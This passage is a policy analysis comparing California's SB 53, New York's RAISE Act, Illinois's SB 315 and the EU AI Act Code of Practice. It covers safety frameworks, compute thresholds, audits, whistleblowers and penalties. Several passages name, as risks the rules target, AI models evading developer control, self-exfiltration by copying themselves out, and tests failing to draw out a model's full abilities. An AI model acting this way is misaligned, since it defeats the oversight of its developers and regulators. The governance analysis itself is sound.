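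The full act, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier AI framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. So a developer's framework can leave out a harm that builds up over thousands of small incidents.

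Even so, the ten topics improve on what came before. The legislature found that developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that their reporting was not consistent or sufficient. A company that had said nothing about internal use, or about who inside the company could steal its model weights, must now take a public position and keep to it. Outsiders can compare companies' answers topic by topic. If a framework leaves a topic out, the Attorney General can sue, because the act penalises a developer that fails to publish a "compliant document", but a weak answer still meets the requirement to address a topic.

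### Revising the framework and reporting on models

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", which lets the developer decide whether to update. If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The act does not define "material" or set a standard for the justification. A developer can apparently loosen a rule and explain why up to 30 days later, and it is unclear whether the developer could rely on the looser version in the meantime.

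The duty to justify a change still puts some pressure on developers. Employees, journalists and competitors can compare the old and new versions, and a company that gives a scientific reason for dropping a commitment may have to defend the science. Without the law, a developer could replace the old text on its website without comment.

Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The basic report is short and gives the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else they did to follow the framework. The system cards that developers already publish with new models can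 serve as the report. Under the sixth topic in the list, the developer itself decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report.

A developer does not have to publish a report on a model it uses only internally, but a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets "another reasonable schedule" by telling the office in writing. They are exempt from the state's public records law.

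Among SB 53's rules, the ban on misleading statements depends least on what a developer's framework contains. It prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so a company that sincerely believed a careless claim could still be liable. A company whose evaluators reasonably disagreed about a test result would probably be safe. A cautious company can avoid most of the risk of liability by claiming little, although it must say something about every major release in its transparency reports.

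Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The Attorney General could therefore seek the full version in a lawsuit, but no official receives it routinely. In Braithwaite's model, the agency would have read the full version before the rules took effect.

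### Where the law departs from Braithwaite's model

SB 53 matches Braithwaite's first step by requiring companies to write rules. He also suggested punishing companies more harshly for having no rules than for breaking them, but SB 53 sets the same maximum penalty for both. Because the amount depends on the severity of the violation, a court could still impose a larger penalty for having no rules.

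Under SB 53, a framework binds the developer without any official having approved it, and no agency can reject it as too weak. The public cannot comment on a draft. Anyone can criticise the published version, but the developer has no duty to reply. SB 53 also has no equivalent of the agency guidelines and engineer's certificate that partly made up for the lack of an approval step in the oil-spill rules.

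SB 53 also does not set a minimum standard of the kind that Braithwaite proposed for coal mines. The California legislature came close in its findings, which say that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but the findings impose no duty. If the body of the act had required due care, a court could have considered whether a framework was good enough.

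SB 53's closest equivalent to Braithwaite's independent compliance group is the ninth framework topic, which requires a developer to describe its internal governance. The people who run the tests need not be independent of those who want to ship the model. If the framework allows executives to reject the testers' advice, nobody has to tell the state when they do. The state does not audit the company's checkers either, and the act gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect a developer or test a model. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) rates the law "vague" on safety, accountability and governance because it does not ban the deployment of dangerous models, require independent audits or create a dedicated regulator. It rates the law "partial" on security and transparency.

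SB 53 does contain the core of enforced self-regulation in its penalties. A large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" is liable to a civil penalty, as is one that omits a required document, fails to report an incident or makes a banned statement. Only the Attorney General can bring the case, so enforcement depends on that office's priorities. Anyone else who thinks a developer broke its promises can complain but cannot sue for the penalty. Cities and counties can't step in with their own rules, because the act overrides any local rule about catastrophic risk from frontier developers adopted since January 2025.

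The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for these companies. The law defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so even the smallest takes in more than $1 million on an average day. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a firm carries out an expensive part of its plan only if the expected penalty for skipping it, P2, exceeds the cost. If a framework calls for delaying a company's main product by a month, P2 alone is far too small to make the company comply. The act does not define a single violation, so the Attorney General might seek a larger sum by counting each model or skipped test separately. A court ruling that a company had broken its own safety rules would probably hurt it more than the fine, by damaging its standing with customers, investors and staff. That harm is hard to estimate, and it is greatest for companies that market themselves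 as careful.

### Employees in place of inspectors

Without inspectors, the state depends on company staff to learn whether a developer keeps promises that outsiders cannot check. The act therefore adds a chapter to the Labor Code that protects whistleblowers at every frontier developer, large or small.

The chapter protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. A company violates SB 53 if it breaks its own framework, so the chapter protects a tester who reports that the company skipped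 a promised evaluation. The first ground does not depend on the framework, so employees can report a danger even if their company's framework is very weak.

If the company retaliates against an employee for a protected report, the employee can sue and recover attorney's fees. The employee must show that the report probably contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues. Contracts that forbid protected reports are illegal, and the company must notify covered staff of their rights.

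Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Anyone who uses it gets a monthly update on the investigation, and officers and directors see the reports every quarter, except any that accuse them. Braithwaite wanted bad news to reach the top of the company so that nobody there could claim ignorance, and this rule has a similar effect. But the compliance director in his proposal had a legal duty to report, while SB 53 only permits employees to speak, and a worried employee may stay silent to keep a good job.

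The definition of a covered employee excludes some people who could be the first to see a problem, such as an engineer on the training team with no safety duties. The act preserves their protection under California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of lawbreaking but lacks the new chapter's special procedures.

### Which models and companies the law covers

The law defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (elementary calculations such as additions or multiplications). The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward for good results) or other material modification of an earlier model. Anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous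 calendar year is a "large frontier developer".

Only large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements. But the chapter's penalty clause covers only large developers, so it sets no fine for smaller ones that break these rules.

Lawmakers often use training computation as a rough measure of how capable a model will be. Developers know the figure before training starts, and applying it takes no judgement. The measure worked while progress came mainly from bigger training runs, but evidence that it was failing appeared in December 2026, when *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presented internal data on how Anthropic's models had improved. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26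 operations to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said these included some models that had advanced the frontier of capabilities. Public estimates of the computation used in the company's training runs had usually been too high.

How many Claude models this puts outside SB 53 depends on how Anthropic counted. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, noted that another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, had confirmed that the figures include reinforcement learning, as the statute requires. This removes the most obvious reason the statutory count might be higher, but another remains. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic and OpenAI both keep training older models and release the results. The statute counts the earlier training toward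 the total, but a company's own figure for each release might not. Nesov also pointed out that the statement concerns "most" models, so the largest, such as Fable and Mythos, may well be above the threshold. SB 53 probably covers Anthropic's biggest models but not several others that many people use.

Anthropic would still be a large frontier developer if it had trained even one model over the threshold, because the definition depends on what the company has ever trained. But most of the duties apply model by model. For a model below the threshold, the developer does not have to publish a transparency report, report incidents (though the act encourages it to), or apply its statutory framework. Anthropic's own framework may cover the model anyway, but it is doubtful that breaking a promise about that model would violate SB 53, because the act defines a framework in terms of catastrophic risk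 and catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models. The Attorney General could reply that a company that publishes one framework for all its models must comply with all of it, and the act's phrase "its own frontier AI framework" gives that argument some support.

A developer efficient enough to keep every model under the compute threshold would not be a frontier developer, however capable its models were. Its employees would also fall outside the whistleblower chapter, which protects only employees of frontier developers. Within those companies, though, the chapter reaches further than the rest of the act. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers any foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model of any size, so an Anthropic employee can report a serious danger from a Claude model that the framework duty does not cover.

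According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models and had already left the 2026 intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face outside regulation. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it had recommended 10^25. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most competitors because he believed that Anthropic trained its models more efficiently. If he is right, Anthropic is arguing against its own short-term interest, which makes its argument more credible. If algorithms keep improving, a threshold of 10^25 could also come to miss capable models.

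Other measures also have defects. Kaplan discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. It does not reflect later reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems, so a legal threshold based on it would miss many important abilities. Direct tests of capability are closer to what lawmakers care about, but a developer would learn only after training whether the law applied.

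The legislature expected the definition to go out of date. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change it. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. A test based on computation does well on the first two criteria but badly on the third, since developers usually keep their numbers secret. Until Kaplan's disclosure, nobody outside Anthropic could have known which Claude models the law covered. The department can only advise, and the Attorney General can no longer change the definition, so any change would require a new bill. As Moses explains, a California bill ordinarily takes effect the following January unless two-thirds of the legislators vote to make it urgent. A fix that passes in 2027 without such a vote would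 start in 2028.

### Putting the law into practice

Ziosi and colleagues treat two of these questions as open design choices for California: which companies the law should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. They argue that the state's initial answers will shape how it manages AI risk for years. One member of the writing group has since moved to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the developers' reports, and another to Anthropic.

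The state cannot easily settle how much detail a framework needs, because the act authorises no agency to make rules about the content of frameworks. The Office of Emergency Services can set up reporting channels and recognise equivalent federal rules on incidents, but it cannot order a developer to be more specific about a threshold. If the Attorney General decided that a vague answer on one of the ten topics did not "describe" the developer's approach, a court would have to agree before the developer owed a penalty. The first public accusation that a company had broken its framework, made against OpenAI in 2026, depended on how the framework was worded. The state could publish non-binding guidance on what a good answer looks like, and companies might follow it to stay out of trouble.

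Ziosi and colleagues regard SB 53 as a first step and say that California needs to build up its capacity to evaluate models. By the time their study appeared, the state had already added some means of verification. Earlier in 2026 Newsom had signed SB 813, which sets up government-approved organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. Moses notes that neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. If someone later sues a developer over harm, an audit under SB 813 can count in the developer's favour but does not decide the case. The state has until May 2027 to publish the criteria for approving the organisations, and the register starts in 2029.

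In September 2026 Newsom also ordered state agencies to work out stronger measures. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release of 18 November, reports that officials recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing of models throughout training, development and deployment, and state powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI. The first two would supply the minimum standard and the audit that SB 53 lacks. In Ayres and Braithwaite's terms, this is a regulator moving up the pyramid after the industry's own rules disappointed it. In the same press release Newsom accused the federal government of letting "the fox" guard the henhouse by leaving regulation to the companies, though SB 53 still leaves them to write the standard.

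These are recommendations, and the legislature would have to enact them. They would also meet resistance from the federal government, whose Justice Department has a task force for challenging state AI laws, including California's. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so Congress could narrow or displace it.

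## New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law

New York ended up with nearly the same law as California, where the governor vetoed a strict bill and signed a milder one a year later. New York's governor instead signed the strict bill and then had it replaced. The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, after lawmakers had agreed to amend it. In her signing memorandum, she objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*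 (2026).

### The ban that New York signed and then repealed

The December version set a standard that the developers had not written themselves. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) barred a large developer from deploying any frontier model that posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or from a model committing what would be a serious crime with no meaningful human intervention. "Deploy" included the developer's own use of the model, except for training and testing.

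The act had two further outside standards. A developer had to put in place "appropriate safeguards" against unreasonable risk, and its written safety protocol had to describe reasonable protections that would reduce the risk if they worked. A company could therefore have fully followed a weak protocol and still broken the law. If two companies release equally dangerous models, SB 53 can punish only the one that promised to hold such a model back, whereas New York's attorney general could have sued both. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation made this case for the RAISE Act in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), arguing that the act gave the public "recourse" against companies that failed to protect it.

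The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) listed the ban first among the differences from California's law, under the heading "Strict Liability". The heading is a little overstated. Strict liability usually makes a company pay even if it was careful, but to decide whether a risk was unreasonable, a court would have had to consider what precautions the company could have taken and what they would have cost.

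Hochul's complaint about specificity was fair, since no agency would have told developers in advance what "unreasonable" meant. The legislature could have answered it by telling an agency to define the term. The amendments created an agency that can write rules, but removed the ban, where rules were most needed. The new text, published by the New York State Senate (2026), repealed the whole article and based its replacement on California's wording. The original act was due to take effect on 19 March, ninety days after Hochul signed it, so the ban seems to have been law for eight days, though nobody appears to have used it.

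The new article also drops or narrows other provisions. The December version let the attorney general demand a nearly unredacted copy of the protocol and required developers to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It also let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction, which might have stopped a release before it did harm, but the new article provides only for fines. Developers would have had to report the theft of model weights whenever it clearly increased the risk of critical harm, but now they must report a theft only if it causes death or injury.

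The amendments widened the law in one respect. The old text counted harm from a person's misuse of a model only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm and the misuse was a probable consequence. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York and California now use a broader test, which requires only that the model "materially contribute" to the harm. The casualty threshold also fell, to California's figure of more than 50. But these definitions now mostly determine which risks a framework must discuss, not which models a developer may release.

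### What New York adds to California's rules

The amended act copies SB 53's duty to write, publish and follow a framework on ten topics, along with its transparency reports and its 10^26 and $500 million thresholds. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the two states' frameworks identical, but the wording differs slightly. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, so a vague answer is harder to defend in New York.

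New York also has an agency for this purpose, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. Large developers pay for the office in proportional shares. A guaranteed budget matters because a lack of money was largely why American officials did not read fish processors' plans in advance.

Before a large developer can build or run a frontier model in New York, it must file a disclosure statement and pay its share. The statement mainly covers the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, though the office can ask for more information. The requirement resembles a licence, but the act does not let the office turn a developer away because its models are unsafe. The office can fine a developer $1,000 a day for not filing, or $365,000 a year, which is trivial for a company with over $500 million in revenue. Wiley Rein's lawyers think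 the attorney general's much larger penalties also apply to a missing statement.

Developers of any size must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has happened or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. California allows 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. As in California, large developers must submit summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, but in New York the office must agree to any other schedule.

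The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, down from $10 million and $30 million in the December version. Violations include a developer breaking its own framework. The higher penalty for later violations makes repeatedly skipping tests more expensive, but even $3 million would not be enough to make a company delay its main product.

New York left out California's protection for whistleblowers. An early draft of the RAISE Act, on the New York State Senate's website, would have protected employees who reported a serious risk even if the company had broken no law, but the legislature removed that protection before passing the bill. The office has no power to enter a company or test its models, so it will need insiders to tell it about broken promises.

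### How far the office's rules could go

The office can "adopt rules and regulations to implement the provisions of this article", and it "may consider" additional requirements to report or publish information. One example in the act is requiring developers to send their frameworks to the office. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the rulemaking authority broad, and Morrison Foerster reads it as a power to impose new reporting duties. A developer could object that "consider" is weaker than "impose", but the office could probably rely on its general power to make rules.

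The office could use this power to remove much of the vagueness that SB 53 allows. Because a framework must describe each topic in detail, the office could define what counts as detail. It might require a developer to state every capability threshold in testable terms, name the tests, and say what happens if a model crosses the threshold. It could also define "material modification", which California's act does not. And it could ask for unredacted frameworks, since the public versions are already online and copies of them would add little.

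Such rules would enforce clarity, but a power to enforce a level of safety is much harder to find in the act. It refers to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", so the company chooses them. The additional requirements that the office may consider all concern information. The attorney general can seek penalties for a missing or non-compliant document, a misleading statement, an unreported incident or a breach of the developer's own framework. A rule that every company must hold back a model that helps novices make a pathogen fits none of these grounds, unless the office treated a framework without that promise as non-compliant. A developer would then argue in court that the office had rewritten the statute. The meat industry's regulator lost its Salmonella limits on similar grounds, for going beyond its powers.

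The framework's first topic, which covers national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices, may offer a way around this. The office could list standards it considers relevant and require each developer to say publicly whether it follows them and, if not, why. A company could still decline to follow them, but it would have to justify its decision against standards that others had written. This is weaker than the default rules Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, which would bind a company that failed to justify its own alternative.

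The act does not give the office the power to approve frameworks, as Braithwaite proposed. The office can receive a framework, and perhaps reject one that omits a topic or covers one in too little detail, but it cannot reject a clear framework for making weak promises. From January 2028 it must report annually to the governor and legislative leaders. The report can include anything the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models and can recommend changes to the law. If the office finds that frameworks have become clearer without becoming stricter, it can use the report to ask for a minimum standard.

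### The people New York has hired

The office, now called Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), got its first full-time employee in September 2026. Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that the hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, is a technology lawyer who had run compliance at an AI security company. His background prepares him better to check whether companies keep their promises than to judge a bioweapons threshold, and American meat inspectors had the same gap in their skills.

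DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers have until 1 January to register. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate enforcement unit, led by Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in her office, and was still hiring for it. DIGIT had apparently not yet proposed rules about the content of frameworks.

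DIGIT may get technical help from a new research centre at Binghamton University, where more than 80 researchers will test advanced AI systems and evaluate safety frameworks, according to Telecompaper's *New AI safety research centre launched in New York State*. They could tell DIGIT which thresholds look too high, though DIGIT would still lack the power to lower them. Hochul has said that the state could look into requiring safeguards such as a "kill switch". This would probably need a new law, because it would regulate how companies build and run their models rather than what they disclose.

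### Illinois and the audit New York dropped

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act or SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The bill text published by the Illinois General Assembly defines catastrophic risk using the same thresholds as California's law, 50 casualties and $1 billion, and likewise requires large developers to publish a framework and justify changes to it. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin only on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

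Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance, which neither California nor New York requires (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). New York came close to requiring an audit first. The early draft that protected whistleblowers also required an annual audit, including a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls and of the "designation and empowerment" of the senior staff responsible for compliance. The Illinois act uses nearly the same words (DLA Piper, 2026). NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes the loss of New York's audit to heavy industry influence, and reports that the technology lobby fought the Illinois bill, though Anthropic and OpenAI did not.

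| | New York, as signed in December 2025 | New York, as amended | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to follow a framework starts | Replaced | January 2027 | January 2026 | January 2028 |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | No | No | No |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower rules in the act | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

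The Illinois audit partly fills a gap that California and New York left. A private auditor does part of the work that Braithwaite gave to government auditors, but the company chooses and pays that auditor. The company also decides what to redact before sending the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency, and publishes a redacted copy and a summary. An early draft of New York's law would have let officials see the full report on request.

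The audit does not solve the circularity, because the auditor measures the company against the act and the company's own framework. NYU Stern's researchers describe it as a check on companies' "own standards". Akerman, a law firm, compares the Illinois law to securities law, under which the state requires disclosure and leaves investors to judge. The comparison is useful but makes the AI audit look stronger than it is, since a financial auditor checks a company's accounts against accounting standards the company did not write.

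An auditor also needs commitments definite enough to check. New York's early draft required protocols specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. If a framework promises only to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, the auditor must either accept the company's judgement or report that the promise cannot be tested. A few such reports would embarrass companies into writing more precisely. But audits also make companies more likely to be caught breaking a promise, which gives them another reason to promise less.

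Developers will probably publish one framework for Illinois, California and New York, so an Illinois audit that finds a breach could also give the other two states' attorneys general evidence for a case. Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market, so a large developer is unlikely to leave them to avoid an audit.

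## The EU Code of Practice

The EU AI Act requires the developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose, regardless of what they commit to in their own frameworks. No American state has imposed such a duty since New York repealed its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. Developers in Europe still write frameworks, but a framework is only evidence that a company has met the duty.

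### Who wrote what

The EU's legislators imposed duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning the companies that put the most advanced models on the European market. A systemic risk is a large-scale risk that comes specifically from what these models can do, and that can spread through the many products built on them. According to RGPD's *Article 55*, an online copy of the main provision, providers must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks from developing the model, putting it on the market or using it. They must also record and report serious incidents.

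The provision does not say how far a company must reduce a risk. The Code of Practice is meant to fill that gap. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies and other interested parties, and it came out on 10 July 2025. Only one of its three chapters, Safety and Security, deals with systemic risk. Matthias Samwald, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake chaired the groups that worked on that chapter.

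Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that following it is an adequate way to show compliance. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than other companies get. Each signatory writes its own framework, following the chapter's specifications.

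Of these texts, only the Act is binding law. Under California's SB 53, by contrast, breaking a framework is itself a violation. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists the grounds on which the Commission can fine a company: infringing the Act, mishandling a request for information, ignoring a measure the Commission has requested, or withholding access to a model. Breaking a framework is not one of them, so if a signatory skipped a test it had promised, the Commission would have to show that the company had infringed the Act as a result. That should usually be easy, since a company that offered its framework as proof of compliance could hardly argue afterwards that the framework was irrelevant.

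### What a signatory's framework must contain

In their chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues ask for a "state-of-the-art" framework that keeps systemic risks acceptable. It must describe when during development the company will run quick checks on a model, the company's criteria for acceptable risk, the safeguards needed at each level of risk, who in the company is responsible, and how the company will update the document. The company must also state whether governments or other outsiders influence decisions to go ahead, and estimate when it will build a model more dangerous than any it has now. SB 53 does not require this estimate, though even a rough one is useful to an agency that has to hire specialists before it needs them.

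A company must have its framework in place within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before it releases the model. It must then carry out the framework by running the quick checks throughout the model's life and a full risk assessment at least once before release. In the full assessment, the company identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

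The company must review the framework every twelve months after a release, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate or staff are not following it. A serious incident or a near miss can trigger an early review, even if it involved another company's model. The review must cover every departure from the framework since the last review and the reasons for it. SB 53 has no equivalent requirement, and an honest account of these departures would give a regulator much of the evidence for a case against the company. The chapter does not require the company to send the review to the AI Office, but the company must keep a record of its key decisions and hand it over on request.

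Signatories must record every change to their framework in a changelog, explaining how and why they made it. California requires a justification only for material modifications and sets no standard for the new text. Under the Code, the revised framework must still be at least state of the art, so a signatory that drops a commitment must also be able to argue that the framework is still among the best available without it.

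### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

For each systemic risk, a signatory defines its own tiers based on what a model can do. These tiers correspond to the capability thresholds in existing frameworks. They must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The company must justify how its tiers keep the risk acceptable and leave a safety margin in case, for example, tests fail to draw out the model's full abilities or users get around a safeguard.

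A signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take whatever steps are needed, which can include withholding, restricting or recalling the model. Every signatory therefore needs a rule for when to stop, which SB 53 does not require.

This is still circular, because a company that sets its top tier high enough will never have to stop. But the Code limits a company's freedom to do this in three ways.

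Signatories choose some of the risks they assess, but all of them must assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. The Code's description of the weapons risk includes making it significantly easier for malicious people to get started. A company would therefore ignore part of that risk if its only biological threshold was a model's ability to help an expert invent a new pathogen.

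Many of the chapter's requirements also depend on the words "appropriate" and "state of the art", which the glossary defines. An appropriate measure is suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. Best practice is what providers of these models accept as the best way to do this, and the state of the art goes beyond it, to the forefront of research, governance and technology. The experts expected that companies would often have to match the state of the art unless a simpler method could conclusively rule out the risk.

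This is close to Braithwaite's idea of holding every coal company to the level of the safest producers. An agency could identify those producers by counting injuries, but nobody can rank AI developers by the catastrophes they have prevented. Best practice also depends on what the industry accepts. If the leading companies all loosened their thresholds, best practice would loosen too, and Zhu's study of past revisions suggests that this could happen. The state of the art is less dependent on those companies because academics and government institutes also contribute to it, though they publish much more about how to test for dangerous capabilities than about where to set thresholds.

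The Code is firmest on protecting a model's files from theft. A signatory must design its security to stop at least a group about as capable as ten experienced professionals, with several months, up to €1 million and its own attack infrastructure, but no existing access to the company. It must also guard against insiders, including AI models trying to copy themselves out. An appendix lists security measures, and a company that departs from one of them must meet the same objective another way and justify its choice to the AI Office. This closely resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's default rules. The experts could probably be this specific because computer security is an established profession with shared standards, unlike testing models for bioweapons risk. The security requirements exempt models less capable than one that anyone can already download.

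### Model reports and outside evaluators

For each model, the company must also give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time of release. The report must explain in detail why the company considers the risks acceptable, how it decided to go ahead, and what foreseeable conditions would make that explanation no longer true. It must also contain the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each. Without the samples, the regulator would have to trust the company's grading. For its most capable models, the company normally updates the report every six months.

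If no independent evaluator took part in the tests, the company must show in its report that one of the Code's exceptions applied. An evaluator is independent if it does not depend on the company financially or operationally and is free to reach its own conclusions. After release, the company must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the model's written reasoning where that exists. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. SB 53 does not guarantee outside evaluators this access or these protections.

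The company still chooses the evaluators, using criteria it publishes. It could choose only friendly ones, but the report must explain the choice, so the AI Office would at least see the company's reasons.

The Code also goes some way towards Braithwaite's independent compliance group. It presumes that a company has allocated responsibility properly if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or product development, and a board committee oversees the whole process. But under the Code, as in California, no one has to tell the regulator when management overrules the person in charge of risk. The company's account of its decision to release a model might reveal this, or might record only that the leadership considered a range of views.

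### What the AI Office sees and what the public sees

| | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Framework and its updates | Full text, within five business days of the company's own sign-off | Summary, where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Model report | Full text by release, or up to 15 business days later if an interim report comes first | Summary, on the same condition |
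| Serious incidents | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No duty to publish |
| Detailed test records and key decisions | On request | No duty to publish |

The deadline for a first incident report is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

Under the Code, a company's safety documents go mainly to a regulator. Under SB 53, the public gets the framework and no official routinely receives the unredacted version. The European arrangement suits technical material that would help an attacker or a competitor, and it lets officials check details that a company would never publish. But journalists, researchers and employees of rival companies, who put much of the pressure on developers in California, get only a summary with sensitive commercial information removed,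 and the company is the first to judge whether publishing even that is necessary.

The difference is smaller in practice because California law already requires the largest signatories to publish a framework. However, outsiders cannot tell whether the published framework contains the same commitments as the one submitted to the EU.

Braithwaite feared that reports written for officials would turn into public relations, and the EU has taken that risk. The random samples and the power to demand underlying records partly address it, because samples and records are harder to polish than a written report.

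### Does anyone approve the framework?

No official has to accept a framework before it takes effect. Under the Code, a framework is "confirmed" once it has received the approvals that the company's own governance procedures require. The company then has five business days to send it to the AI Office. Since a company can confirm its framework two weeks before a release, officials may have about a week to read it before the release. They may get the full model report only afterward.

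Wording elsewhere in the chapter confirms that the AI Office can receive a document without approving it. A company can skip some steps for a new model that is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model". An older model can qualify if, among other conditions, the company has judged its risks acceptable and the AI Office has received the report on it, whether or not the office agrees with that report.

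The Commission and the AI Board have approved the Code, which is a template for companies' frameworks, so their approval doesn't settle whether a particular company has set its thresholds in the right place. A Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, is supposed to keep companies' application of the Code consistent. It could bring weaker frameworks up to the level of better ones. It could also become the kind of cosy setting that worried Braithwaite's critics, because its members are the regulator and the companies it regulates.

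The closest equivalent to Braithwaite's approval step comes later, when the Commission already has a case against a company. Under the Act, the Commission can accept commitments from the company and make them binding by a formal decision. If the company breaks them, the Commission can reopen the case. This is almost exactly Braithwaite's sequence, but it covers one company and one problem at a time.

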